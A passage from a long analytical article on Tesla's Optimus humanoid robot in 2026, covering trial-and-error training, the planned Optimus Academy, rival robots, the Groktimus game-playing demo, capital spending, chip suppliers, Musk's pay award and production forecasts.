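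Δw = α (R − b) ∇_w log p_w(a | o, g)

During practice the robot varies its movements a little, and p_w is the probability that the network gives the movement it actually made. R is the score, b is the usual score, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The remaining term is the change in the weights that would make that movement more likely. If the robot usually places six brackets correctly, an attempt that places eight gives R − b = 2, so the software makes the movements in that attempt more likely. An attempt that places three gives −3, so the software makes its movements less likely. After many thousands of attempts, the robot may find a way to pick up brackets that no worker showed it.

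The score has to measure whether the robot did the task correctly. If the camera looks straight down, a bracket lying loosely across a slot may count as correctly placed, and the robot will learn to leave brackets like that. Many useful jobs, such as tidying a bench, have no obvious score, so a person or another AI system has to judge the result.

Somebody also has to tip the brackets back into the bin after each attempt, unless the robot can do it. In a simulation, software resets the tray instantly and no fingers wear out. But it is hard to simulate accurately how a soft fingertip slides over oily metal, so a robot that has mastered the simulated tray may still fumble the real one. 易 reports that Tesla plans to combine practice in simulation with practice on real robots.

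### Why Tesla needs an Academy

Tesla could collect driving data from cars that customers bought and drove for their own use, so it never had to build a fleet just for that purpose. Every trip could provide camera images paired with a human driver's steering and braking, and when a driver takes over from FSD, that marks a probable mistake. By July 2026, nearly 1.5 million customers had paid for the software. But few people would buy a humanoid robot that can't yet do anything useful, so Tesla has to build the first fleet at its own expense.

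Even Tesla's driving data does not transfer perfectly from one car to another. Musk said in July that because the Cybercab's chassis was new, the company had to collect miles in Cybercabs with added steering wheels and pedals before it could put many of them on the road. If a new Tesla car needs its own data despite the millions of Teslas already driving, a robot arm will need data that videos of human arms can't provide. Elluswamy expected practice to close "any minor form factor gaps" between robots and people, but calling the gaps minor seems optimistic while Tesla is still changing the hand.

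Tesla's approach to teaching Optimus tasks it was not programmed for is the Optimus Academy. On the October earnings call, Musk said the company needed 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising a wide range of tasks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). He and Elluswamy called the method self-play, by which they meant something closer to a child playing with blocks. In AI research, the term usually describes a program playing a game against copies of itself.

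If 10,000 robots each practise for 16 hours a day, they produce 160,000 robot-hours a day, and 20,000 robots produce twice that. At two minutes per tray, including the reset, the smaller Academy could make 4.8 million attempts at the bracket job every day. But Tesla wants the robots to learn many tasks. If 1,000 tasks shared the time equally, each would still get 160 robot-hours, or 4,800 attempts, a day.

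The cars would still produce more hours. If each of the 1.5 million FSD customers drove for an hour a day, their total would be more than nine times the hours practised by 10,000 robots. But an hour of robot practice may well be more useful than an hour of driving, because Tesla can choose what a robot practises and let it repeat mistakes such as dropping brackets. Much driving consists of following a lane, and car owners would not accept crashes as practice.

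Variety may matter more than the number of hours. Ten thousand robots filling identical trays under identical lights would mostly record the same thing, so staff would have to keep changing the parts, furniture and lighting. If one attendant could look after 20 robots, refilling bins and picking up any robots that fall, the smaller Academy would need 500 attendants per shift.

Tesla also has to build the 10,000 robots first, which would take about 29 weeks at 350 a week or ten weeks at 1,000 a week. The Academy could take the Fremont line's entire output for several months, leaving no robots to sell. In 2025, Tesla reportedly dropped its plan to build thousands of robots because they would not have been very useful. It now needs thousands so that they can become useful through practice, which is a fairly expensive bet. 易 points out that nobody in the industry has yet established a stable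 link between how many robots a company builds and how well they work.

Another risk is that the robots will practise with hands that Tesla later replaces. A new finger with a different shape or softness would make some of the old data less useful, for the same reason that a new Cybercab chassis did. Elluswamy said that human demonstrations would come first, and those recordings, at least, don't go out of date when Tesla redesigns the robot.

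### What Optimus could do by autumn 2026

Lambert wrote in September that, according to The Information, the robots could not handle generalized tasks, and those in Tesla's factories did only the jobs that staff had prepared them for. His account is the best evidence of the robots' ability at that time.

Robots vary widely in how well they generalize. A robot that has learned the bracket job might fail when somebody turns the tray by 30 degrees, when the brackets are a new shape, or when the bench is in another room. Or it might handle all of these changes but be unable to do a different job, such as wrapping the brackets in paper. Musk's definition of a generalized task requires the robot to do a different job, which is the hardest of these abilities. Published accounts of the September report don't make clear which of them Optimus had.

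In October, Musk said Tesla was still working through problems with the AI architecture, Lambert reports. The architecture determines how much past video the network can use and how a spoken request affects the robot's movements, among other things. Musk's statement was more cautious than Elluswamy's in July, when Elluswamy said he was very confident because the team behind FSD was now working on Optimus. More data cannot fix every architectural problem. For example, a network that retains only the last few seconds of video cannot track which of two identical bins the robot has already emptied, however many hours it has practised. But engineers can still use the Academy's recordings to train an improved network.

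Tesla plans to put its next chip, AI5, into the robots around April 2027. A faster chip lets the robot run a larger network without slowing its reactions, but Tesla still has to choose the network's structure.

### Musk's claim about other robots

Musk said in July that no humanoid robot could do generalized tasks and that the impressive demonstrations online were either pre-programmed or remote-controlled. By then, several companies had published work that fits neither description. In these systems, as in Tesla's, a trained network turns camera images and a request into movements.

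The chipmaker Nvidia tested one on a real humanoid, the Fourier GR-1, in its paper *GR00T N1* (2025). In a test close to the bracket job, the robot had to put unfamiliar objects into containers it had not seen in training. It succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts (73%), but with so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 89%. After further training on particular tasks, the robot succeeded about 77% of the time on average, compared with 46% for an older method trained on the same demonstrations. The researchers noted that their work concentrated on short jobs at a table.

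A 73% success rate is impressive for research but poor for a factory. A robot that had to place ten objects, with one try at each, would place all ten less than 5% of the time. With a second try at each object it missed, it would place all ten just under half the time, provided a failed attempt did not knock the object out of reach.

The American start-up Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 (2025) on wheeled robots with two arms, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. They put dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket. A model trained on data from about 100 places did nearly as well in a new home as one trained with data from that home. This supports Tesla's plan to train on a lot of data, but suggests that it should use a variety of rooms as well as more robots. The robots still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened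 and closed the same drawer several times. The results don't directly contradict Musk, because a robot on wheels is not a humanoid in the usual sense.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, came closer to doing so in February 2025. It presented Helix, a model trained on about 500 hours of remotely controlled work, and showed two robots responding to a spoken request by putting away groceries that neither had handled before. At 160,000 robot-hours a day, the Academy would record 500 hours in under five minutes, although an hour of trial and error usually teaches less than an hour of good demonstrations. Figure's evidence is weaker than Nvidia's 15 attempts because it was a company video without a success rate.

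Musk's claim is therefore too strong if it means that every humanoid follows a script or a remote operator. Humanoids could already handle some unfamiliar objects in early 2025, and newer models have probably improved. But none of these three results shows a humanoid doing whatever job a person asks for as reliably as a factory needs. If Musk meant that no humanoid could do that, he may well have been right, but Optimus could not do it either.

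Tesla's rivals may not need 10,000 robots to catch up. The Chinese brokerage CSC Financial, cited by 中新经纬, argues that general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 show promise in controlling robots. If a model has already learned what a tray is for, mostly from text and video, a company might need to train it much less on real robots. Another brokerage, Zheshang Securities, is closer to Tesla's view and expects high-quality data from robots' physical interactions to become essential. Tesla's position is strongest if Zheshang is right, since few companies could afford to keep so many robots off the market.

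### The promised video

On the October call, Musk promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks Tesla had not programmed would come within a month or two, which meant by 21 December at the latest. By 19 November, he was saying it would come within the next two months, or by about mid-January 2027, according to 中新经纬's summary of an interview. He said the video would be "authentic", with no fixed script, remote operator or specially controlled setting. Tesla does not appear to have released it by 5 December.

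Tesla also planned to demonstrate Optimus 3 live at the Humanoids Summit in San Mateo, California, on 1 and 2 December, but it is unclear whether it did. The video of a hand lifting a raspberry, which Tesla's British branch posted on 5 December, shows a few chosen feats of dexterity but not what Musk had described, which was someone giving the robot a new task.

Viewers have reason to ask how Tesla makes such videos. At the company's 2024 event, one robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human", according to Fortune (2025), but Tesla had not advertised this. In October 2025, Musk said that a clip of Optimus practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated". Even if that is true, a robot that can perform a trained routine without a remote operator may be unable to do anything else. It is harder to prove on film that a robot was not programmed for a task, because viewers can't see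 what it practised beforehand. Such a video would be more convincing if someone from outside Tesla chose the task on the spot and Tesla included the failed attempts.

### Groktimus

Musk's companies did give one live demonstration that week, but without a robot. On 1 December, US time, an AI system called Groktimus played the computer game *Diablo IV* on a livestream. Tesla built it with SpaceX, which develops the Grok AI models. *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (henry, 2026) describes a level 41 character fighting monsters alongside three human players on the game's "Hard" setting, completing a task and returning to town for the reward.

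Groktimus grew out of a project called Digital Optimus, which Musk had described in July as driving a computer screen the way Tesla's software drives a car. The system takes in live video of the screen and outputs mouse movements and key presses, without reading the game's memory. Most earlier AI agents that operate computers take a screenshot, choose an action, carry it out and repeat. This works for filling in forms but is too slow for combat in a game.

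Groktimus has two networks. A small, fast one uses the last five seconds of video to choose the next mouse movement or key press, while a much larger Grok model plans tactics and decides how to develop the character. A robot could divide its work the same way. The large model would turn "pack these brackets for shipping" into a series of steps, and the fast one would move the fingers. Figure's Helix similarly paired a slow network with a fast one in 2025, so the idea is not unique to Tesla.

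Elluswamy wrote on X that Groktimus uses the same technology as FSD and Optimus. This could mean that the systems share trained weights, or only that Tesla builds and trains them in similar ways. If they share only methods, Groktimus's skill at *Diablo IV* is little evidence of what the robot's own network has learned.

Some viewers doubted that the AI was really playing the game. An on-screen panel showed the keys and mouse positions Groktimus was using, but according to henry, some of Musk's critics objected that this proved only that input reached the game, not that it came from the AI. Some Korean viewers suspected that a person had briefly taken over. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) reports that foreign media also saw a need to verify the technology. Musk had warned that he would be using an early test version and that the stream might be embarrassing.

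If the stream was genuine, it is decent evidence that Tesla can build a network that reacts to live video quickly enough for a fast game, with a larger model directing it. It is much weaker evidence that the network can generalize. Groktimus may have practised *Diablo IV* for thousands of hours, and its three human companions could have done much of the fighting. A game Groktimus had never played would be a better test.

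The differences are greater for physical work. A slightly stretched cable makes a robot's finger land off target, a problem that mouse clicks don't have. The robot must also judge how hard to squeeze a bracket, which has no equivalent in the game. If it falls over, it may need repairs, whereas a game character that dies can start again at once. Tesla can also run many copies of a game on ordinary computers, so Groktimus avoids the shortage of data that the Academy is meant to fix.

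Musk has a practical use for this skill in the physical robot. He said in July that Optimus needs to know what to do when it walks up to a touch screen. Many factory machines have such screens, and a robot that could use them would not need a special connection to each machine.

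## What Tesla spent in 2026 on robots, factories and chips

Tesla does not publish what Optimus costs and has reported no revenue from the robot. Its accounts divide revenue into cars, energy and services, with no separate line for robots. They do show how much the whole company spent while it prepared to build the robots.

Capital spending buys things that last for years, such as buildings, machines and computers, and reduces profit gradually. For example, a $1 billion production line that Tesla expects to use for ten years would reduce its profit by about $100 million a year. Research and development spending reduces profit much sooner. On the July earnings call, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said research-related costs included preparing to produce the Semi, Optimus and the Cybercab (Tesla's transcript), so they include part of the cost of starting the Fremont line.

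The table gives the main figures in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash the business generates minus its capital spending. The third-quarter 2026 figures come from 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, and the rest come from Tesla's second-quarter update.

| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28.10 | 22.39 | 28.24 | 28.05 |
| Research and development | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.37 | 2.76 |
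| Operating income | 1.62 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Capital spending | 2.25 | 2.49 | 5.79 | 4.73 |
| Free cash flow | 3.99 | 1.44 | −1.09 | 1.53 |

Third-quarter revenue was almost the same as a year earlier, but operating income fell 56%, or about $910 million, to $718 million. Research spending rose 69%, or $1.13 billion, which was more than enough to account for the fall.

In *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, Lambert (2026) links the lower income to rising spending on AI and Optimus. That is probably right, but nobody outside Tesla can say how much of the extra $1.13 billion went to the robot. The FSD team also works on Optimus, and Cortex 2, Tesla's newer training computer in Texas, serves both. When engineers improve a network that cars and robots share, any split of their pay between the two is partly arbitrary.

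### The capital budget

Tesla began the year expecting to spend about $20 billion on capital projects. In April it raised the figure to more than $25 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Tesla ramps 2026 capital spend plan to $35b for AI, robotics* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Australian dollars. Taneja repeated the higher figure in July and said spending would grow for another two or three years. The projects he listed included robot production capacity, the Robotaxi fleet, a chip plant, solar manufacturing and AI computers.

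In October Tesla cut its 2026 capital spending forecast back to the original figure, "in excess of $20 billion". Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*, found the change in the quarterly report Tesla filed with the US securities regulator. The shareholder letter published the same day did not mention it.

Tesla did not say what it would spend less on, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026), a Reuters story. Taneja explained that Tesla was managing its capital efficiently and planned to pay for most of the spending out of operating cash flow, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026). Relying on cash flow was a change of emphasis from July, when Taneja was arranging to borrow up to $30 billion.

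Part of the apparent slowdown in Tesla's spending comes from when it pays its bills. At the end of September, Tesla had not yet paid for $3.67 billion of the equipment and construction on its books, up from $2.63 billion three months earlier. Adding that increase to the $4.73 billion it paid in cash gives about $5.8 billion for the quarter, still below the $7.5 billion analysts had expected.

Tesla spent $13.01 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would need to spend a record $7 billion or so in the fourth quarter to reach its reduced budget of $20 billion. The old budget would have required about $12 billion that quarter, more than twice what Tesla has ever spent in a quarter.

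The positive free cash flow in the third quarter also makes Tesla's finances look a little better than they were. According to Lambert's breakdown, $2.59 billion of the cash came from changes in working capital, the money tied up in things like unsold cars and unpaid invoices. Tesla delivered about 22,000 more cars than it built, turning inventory into cash, which it can't do every quarter. Without the working-capital changes, free cash flow would have been about −$1.1 billion.

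None of this shows whether Tesla cut spending on Optimus. In the filing, Tesla attributes the year's spending mainly to "SI initiatives", including data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* explains that SI stands for "Super Intelligence", Tesla's label for its AI work. The filing also lists factories and "company-operated SI-enabled assets", a phrase that fits Robotaxis and might also cover robots in the Optimus Academy. Tesla wants 400 megawatts of training computers by the end of 2026, roughly double what it listed in July.

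### AI5 and its three suppliers

Optimus needs an onboard chip because it could drop what it was holding while waiting for a distant data center to respond. Tesla designs these chips and pays other companies to make them. The next one, AI5, will go into Optimus before cars. In July, Musk hoped AI5 would reach volume production around the middle of 2027. Tesla later planned to put it into robots around April 2027. That is slightly before volume production, but the first robots would need only a small number of chips.

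Two companies will make AI5. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC will use what the industry calls a 3-nanometer process, and its version should arrive first, according to Jin (2026), in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*. Samsung will use a newer 2-nanometer process at its factory in Taylor, Texas. In July, Samsung's version reached tape-out, when engineers send the finished design to the factory. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, traces the news to a LinkedIn post that a Samsung engineer later deleted. TSMC's version had taped out several months earlier, according to Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*.

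Using two suppliers protects Tesla if one has trouble, but their processes differ enough that engineers have to lay out and test the chip twice. *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (황, 2026) lists the steps that remain between tape-out and volume production, which are sample chips, performance tests, and work on the yield (the share of chips that function). Samsung has a contract with Tesla worth about 22.7 trillion won (roughly $16 billion) and will make the next chip, AI6, at Taylor as well.

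The third supplier, the American company Micron, provides memory, which AI data centers have made scarce and expensive. In July Musk thanked Micron for a "very significant allocation on reasonable terms". By October Tesla had cut the memory it planned for each chip by a third, to 72 gigabytes for AI5 and 144 for AI6, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026). The same supply of memory can therefore equip 50% more chips.

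Musk said the reduction would not affect Optimus. Micron estimates that a robot needs 200 gigabytes of working memory, nearly three times what one AI5 will have. Micron sells memory, so its estimate may be too high. But if it is roughly right, Tesla will have to use more than one chip per robot or fit its network into less memory than Micron thinks practical.

### Terafab

Musk argues that outside suppliers can't make enough chips for the number of robots he has in mind, so Tesla plans to build a very large chip plant, Terafab, with his rocket company, SpaceX. He said in July that without Terafab, Tesla would be limited in how many robots it could make "because we simply won't have enough AI chips". The plant would have to make both memory chips and logic chips, which do the calculating. It would also have to package them, which means joining chips together and connecting them to a circuit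 board.

By a rough calculation, the Fremont line probably does not need such a plant. Suppose AI5 measures 20 mm by 20 mm and 70% of the chips work. A 300 mm silicon wafer would then yield about 100 good chips. With one chip per robot, a million robots a year would take 10,000 wafers, or about 830 a month. Large chip factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so this would be a modest order for Samsung or TSMC.

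Building ten million robots a year, the Texas factory's long-term capacity, would take about 8,300 wafers a month, or twice that with two chips per robot. Tesla's cars and data centers also need chips, and other customers are competing for the same chip factories. Musk's argument is much stronger at that scale, especially for memory, which Micron was already rationing when Tesla was making hardly any robots.

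A chip shortage is unlikely to hold back Optimus 3 in 2027, though it could plausibly hold back Optimus 4 in the 2030s. At several hundred robots a week, Tesla will run short of hands long before it runs short of chips. An AI5 delay would matter more in the near term, because the chip is due to enter volume production at about the time Musk forecast high volume for the robot. Tesla could keep building robots with an older chip, but it might then have to replace the computer in thousands of them.

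By July Tesla had ordered equipment for a smaller development plant in Austin, where engineers could design, make, package and test a chip in one building, which should let them try new ideas quickly. In its update, Tesla described the project as in its early stages, and Musk had not yet announced a site for Terafab. Musk said that Samsung and TSMC were investing tens of billions of dollars in their American factories. If Terafab costs a similar amount, it could exceed Tesla's entire capital budget for 2026.

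### What a million robots would bring in

Musk's usual price range for Optimus is $20,000 to $30,000, which he gave at Tesla's October 2024 event as a long-term figure for large-scale production. Tesla does not appear to have announced a firm price since. The most recent indication came in December, when Tesla said the robot's production cost was nearing the Cybercab's. Musk has said the Cybercab should sell for less than $30,000, so a robot that costs about as much to make might earn little or no profit at $20,000.

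Tesla's car revenue over the four quarters to September 2026 was about $75 billion. The table compares this with what Tesla would earn from robots if it sold every one it made at a single price and had no income from software or repairs.

| Robots sold in a year | Revenue at $20,000 | Revenue at $30,000 | Compared with car revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.3% to 2% |
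| 1 million | $20 billion | $30 billion | 27% to 40% |
| 10 million | $200 billion | $300 billion | 2.7 to 4 times |

Fifty thousand robots a year is close to the rate of 1,000 a week that managers reportedly wanted by the end of 2026. If Tesla could sell all 50,000, they would bring in about as much as its cars do in five to seven days, which would not cover two months of research spending at the third-quarter rate.

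A million robots would make a real difference to Tesla's revenue but less to its share price, because investors already valued the company at $1.53 trillion in October, according to 凤凰网's *路透社：特斯拉AI转型承压，2026全年支出目标降幅约20%* (2026). If the robots matched Tesla's company-wide gross margin of 19.6% in the third quarter, a million of them would earn $4 billion to $6 billion a year before research costs and tax. If investors paid a generous 50 times $5 billion, that would justify $250 billion, or about a sixth of Tesla's market value. Tesla would need the Texas factory, higher margins or another way of charging for Optimus to justify much more than that.

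Tesla could rent out its robots instead of selling them. A robot that worked 4,000 hours a year at $5 an hour would bring in $20,000 every year, and Tesla would collect rent on robots from several years' production at the same time. In its July update, Tesla said it expected profits from AI, software and its fleet to grow alongside those from hardware. But nobody will rent a robot by the hour unless it does an hour's useful work, while Tesla can sell one to a buyer who only wants to experiment with it.

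All of these sums are also for some years ahead. Press accounts of Musk's October forecast differ on when outside customers will get their first robots. Lambert says around the end of 2027. 凤凰网, summarizing Reuters, reports that Tesla may need until then to solve the problems with the supply chain, training data and hands, and about another year to deliver the robots.

### The pay award and the "robot army"

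Musk has a personal financial incentive for Tesla to deliver a million robots. The pay award that Tesla's board proposed in 2025 consists of twelve equal blocks of shares. According to that year's proxy statement to shareholders, Musk earns each block when Tesla reaches both a market value target and one of twelve operating milestones. Besides the million robots, the milestones are 20 million vehicles, 10 million FSD subscriptions, a million Robotaxis in operation, and eight profit targets.

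Tesla has made less visible progress on the robot milestone than on the others. It has delivered more than 10 million vehicles and had 1.74 million FSD subscriptions by the end of September. Tesla reports both figures in its quarterly updates, using the award's definitions, but gives no number for robots. Making a million robots would take about 55 years at 350 a week, or one year at the Fremont line's design capacity.

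Musk could earn most of the award without Optimus, since the robots are only one of twelve milestones. The market-value targets may matter more to how he talks about the robot. They start at $2 trillion and rise to $8.5 trillion, so Tesla's value would have to rise about 30% from its October level before he earned anything. That value depends partly on investors' hopes for Optimus, which gives Musk an incentive to be optimistic about it in public. But he has repeatedly warned that production will be slow.

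Musk presented the award as more about influence than money. On the October 2025 earnings call, he said he felt uneasy about building a "robot army" without "strong influence" over the company, according to the brokerage platform Longport. Tesla's filings (2025) show that on 27 October board chair Robyn Denholm campaigned for the award in a letter to shareholders and on CNBC, and that the Optimus account on X joined in. Shareholders approved the award in November.

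The worry is reasonable if Tesla builds millions of capable robots, because whoever runs the company could change what they all do with a software update. But the award does not give Musk influence when he would first need it. He receives the shares as Tesla grows, and a fleet large enough to be worrying could exist before he has earned many of them. The shares also give him both money and votes, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more to him.

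### For and against the spending

Musk argues that the robots and Robotaxis will earn far more than they cost. In April he called the higher spending "well justified" by future revenue, according to Equibles, and in July he promised returns on capital that would perhaps be Tesla's best ever. In October 2025 he told investors that Optimus could help end poverty and become an outstanding surgeon, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* (2025).

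苏, writing for the technology site of the Chinese company Tencent, is more cautious, arguing that the new businesses are not yet commercial enough to change Tesla's finances and that the transition could be long and painful. Cars still bring in nearly three-quarters of Tesla's revenue, and their sales fell 3% in the third quarter from a year earlier.

Shareholders seemed to dislike both Tesla's spending in July and its spending cut in October. The shares fell 13% after Tesla reported record capital spending, according to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026), though weak earnings also contributed. After the October cut, they were down 5% before the market opened, The News International reported in *Tesla drops as spending cuts raise questions about AI and robotics plans* (2026).

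The October reaction makes sense for investors who bought the shares because of robots. Ryan Lee of Direxion, which sells funds tied to Tesla's share price, told Reuters that the lower spending suggested "less of an 'all-in' approach" to AI than he would expect from Musk. Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer of Karobaar Capital, said that lower spending was good news only if it did not sacrifice growth. He wanted to know whether Tesla had just moved the spending from one quarter to another or Robotaxi and Optimus were much further behind than expected. The unpaid equipment bills support the first explanation for only about $1 billion of the third quarter's shortfall. Fourth-quarter spending well below $7 billion would support the second.

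An analyst from Barclays asked Musk in July whether Tesla was already spending as fast as it sensibly could. Musk said he had told his team to spend as quickly as possible "without it being too wasteful", because finishing sooner was worth some inefficiency. The reasoning is sound in principle. If a finished factory is worth V to Tesla on the day it opens, and money loses a fraction of its value each year at a discount rate r, then opening d years earlier is worth

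V × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^d)

If a factory is worth $5 billion and the discount rate is 10%, opening it a year early is worth about $450 million, so Tesla would still gain if rushing construction wasted less than that.

The calculation assumes that production is limited by factory capacity. That may be true of a battery plant when Tesla has more car orders than batteries, but it is doubtful for Optimus. If the robot factory opens a year before Tesla has a durable hand, it will spend that year making few robots, or many that need new hands. Tesla would have paid extra to open early and gained very little. The next dollar is probably better spent on research on the hand than on a faster start in Texas, and research is the part of the budget that Tesla has kept increasing.

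## October to December 2026: production declared, customer deliveries set for late 2027

In its third-quarter update on 21 October 2026, Tesla announced that it had started producing Optimus on the high-volume lines at Fremont. The update changed the robot's status from "Construction" to "Early Ramp". Tesla called these robots its first production-quality humanoids. It also wrote that the robot's design and production methods could still change, according to EconoTimes.

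Production quality describes how Tesla makes a robot more than how well the robot works. 易 explains that Tesla considers its current process proven capable of making a product for sale. For example, a production-quality finger bracket comes out of the same mold as the next hundred thousand and fits without filing. A robot made entirely of such parts can still have a hand that breaks within a month. So Tesla's description does not contradict press reports that the company has no plans to sell the robots it is building now.

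Optimus moved quickly through the stages Tesla uses to report progress. In July it was one stage behind the Semi factory in Nevada, which was at "Commissioning". 苏 reports that both had started production by October.

### A line without a capacity figure

Tesla publishes an installed annual capacity for every car line but left the robot's blank. In the October update, the Cybercab, then in only its second quarter of production, and the Cybertruck are each listed at more than 125,000 a year. The Model 3 and Model Y lines at Fremont are listed at more than 550,000.

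The gap is odd because Musk told analysts the same day that the "vast majority" of a line capable of a million robots a year was in place, as Owens reports. Both can be true, because the slowest station limits the whole line. If Tesla had installed 95 of 100 stations, each able to handle 20,000 robots a week, but the last five assembled hands at a temporary bench that managed only 700, most of the line would be in place but it could make only about 36,000 robots a year. Tesla may also not know the figure yet, since a new finger design could slow a machine it has already installed.

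### When production began

Tesla does not appear to have published the date when the permanent line produced its first robot. On 22 July the company was still installing equipment and expected to start "soon", so the line produced its first robot within the following three months. Other starting dates are just as defensible, depending on what "production" means.

| Meaning of "production" | When it began | Whose account |
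|---|---|---|
| A working Optimus 3 prototype | By the end of March 2026 | Musk |
| Small-batch trial builds | Second quarter of 2026 | Unnamed people, through the press |
| Several hundred robots a week | August 2026 | Unnamed people, through the press |
| First robots from the permanent line | Between 22 July and 21 October 2026 | Tesla |
| Output near design capacity | Late 2027 or later | Musk's forecast |
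| Delivery to outside customers | Around the end of 2027 | Musk's forecast |

The second row is the least certain. If some of the spring robots were still version 2.5, trial builds of Optimus 3 began later than the table shows.

If workers used the permanent line's new stations to build the several hundred robots a week that Lambert reported, August is the most likely month for the start of production on that line. If they worked at benches beside an unfinished line, production in Tesla's sense may have begun as late as October. "High-volume" refers to the line's intended output, so the term can apply even in a week when the line makes 50 robots.

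### In production before its unveiling

By October Tesla was producing a robot it had not formally shown to the public. A year earlier, Musk had planned to unveil Optimus 3 in February or March 2026 and had promised it would look "so real that you'll need to poke it" to believe it was a robot, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). In January Tesla put the first-quarter date in writing, according to The Verge's *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon*. At the end of March Musk said the robot needed finishing touches. In April he moved the unveiling to around the middle of the year, which Electrek described as another delay, and Tesla missed that date too.

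Musk has also said he is waiting because rivals would copy the robot. The concern has some basis, since a competitor could use a good video to count the joints in a finger, see where the palm folds and estimate how fast the wrist turns. But the risk was the same in October 2025, when Musk named a month. Secrecy also protects the less important part of the design. A video would not show what the gears are made of or how Tesla hardens them, and Tesla is still struggling to make those gears durable. Once outside customers have robots, a rival can get one and take it apart.

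Tesla lost little by waiting to unveil Optimus. A carmaker unveils a new model early partly to collect orders, and Tesla was not taking any for the robot. It could also keep changing the hand without anyone comparing the result with a published specification. The delay was worse for people outside the company, who still couldn't check Musk's claim in March that no other robot was close. They had only the unconfirmed images from Tesla's app.

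On 5 and 6 December Tesla exhibited an Optimus at an ice-rink event at Battersea Power Station in London. It waved to visitors and handled objects on a table, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026), an article on a British news site. This was almost certainly not the awaited unveiling of Optimus 3. Two other outlets identified the robot as version 2.5, though both relied on posts from accounts that follow Tesla. On its event page, Tesla promised only a "real-life Optimus robot" without naming a version, and it would surely have mentioned that it was showing a new robot for the first time.

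Tesla may have sent the older robot because Musk was worried about copying or, more simply, because it had a version 2.5 to spare and trusted it to work reliably while people took selfies with it all weekend. Tesla does not appear to have formally unveiled Optimus 3 by the time the exhibition closed.

### The October forecasts

On the October earnings call, Musk gave separate dates for the factory and for customers. He expected Fremont to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week. Lambert and 易 both report this as at least a year, a slight change that makes a year the minimum, where Musk's wording suggests it is possible. On either wording, full output would come no earlier than late October 2027, and any later date would still fit Musk's forecast.

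The customer delivery date depends less on the factory than on solving the problems with the AI, the electromechanical design and the robot's durability. Musk expected Tesla to solve them around the end of 2027 and to start delivering to other companies then. If the hands take six months longer, deliveries will presumably be delayed by six months too, however many robots Fremont can make. 易 adds that nobody should expect large-scale sales in 2027.

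Owens summarizes the same forecast as customer shipments "next year". This is accurate, but a delay of only a few days would push a date at the end of December into 2028.

Tesla wants to start with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or need someone around the clock. Robots suit these jobs because people dislike the work and employers have to pay several shifts to cover it. But the jobs would also wear out a robot's hands faster, because a robot working day and night grasps 50% more objects than one working two eight-hour shifts. The first customers would therefore need more durable hands than most later buyers, and Tesla's hands currently lack the durability they need.

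### The shareholder meeting

At the shareholder meeting in Texas on 3 December, Musk said that Tesla should have "a very useful robot" made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He did not say how many robots a week would count as "at scale" or promise a million in 2027. Hale (2026) points out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk had given the same window six weeks earlier, in October.

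Reports of the meeting disagree about when people will have the robot at home. Modern Robotics & A.I. understood Musk to mean that it could reach homes in roughly a year, and the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 told readers in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (2026) that they would be able to buy one in about a year. 凤凰网科技 reported a slower schedule, in which deliveries to outside customers start around the end of 2027, with industrial work first and homes later as output grows. The slower schedule agrees best with what Musk said in October. Tesla doesn't yet trust the robot with a supervised factory job, so it is unlikely to be doing housework twelve months later.

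Musk also predicted that Optimus would eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue and the Cybercab about 15%, but gave no date. If Tesla's existing car business stayed at about $75 billion a year and made up the remaining 5%, total revenue would be $1.5 trillion, including $1.2 trillion from Optimus. To reach that, Tesla would have to sell 40 to 60 million robots a year at $20,000 to $30,000 each, or four to six times the long-term capacity of the Texas factory. The number would be lower if the car business shrank or customers also paid for software, but the prediction is clearly for a later decade than the one about late 2027.

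According to 量子位, Musk said that scaling up production was 10 to 100 times harder than designing the prototype, and that no direct rival was really capable of mass production. The second claim is hard to accept as stated, because AgiBot had already shipped thousands of robots that year, while Tesla had shipped none to customers. The claim would be stronger if he meant hundreds of thousands a year, but Tesla has not shown that it can make that many either.

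According to a figure from the meeting, a million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, or 14 per robot. 量子位 puts that at six times the world's current output, which implies world production of about 2.3 million a year. If Tesla bought that entire output, it could build about 167,000 robots a year, or 3,200 a week. Building 1,000 a week would take almost a third of the world's supply.

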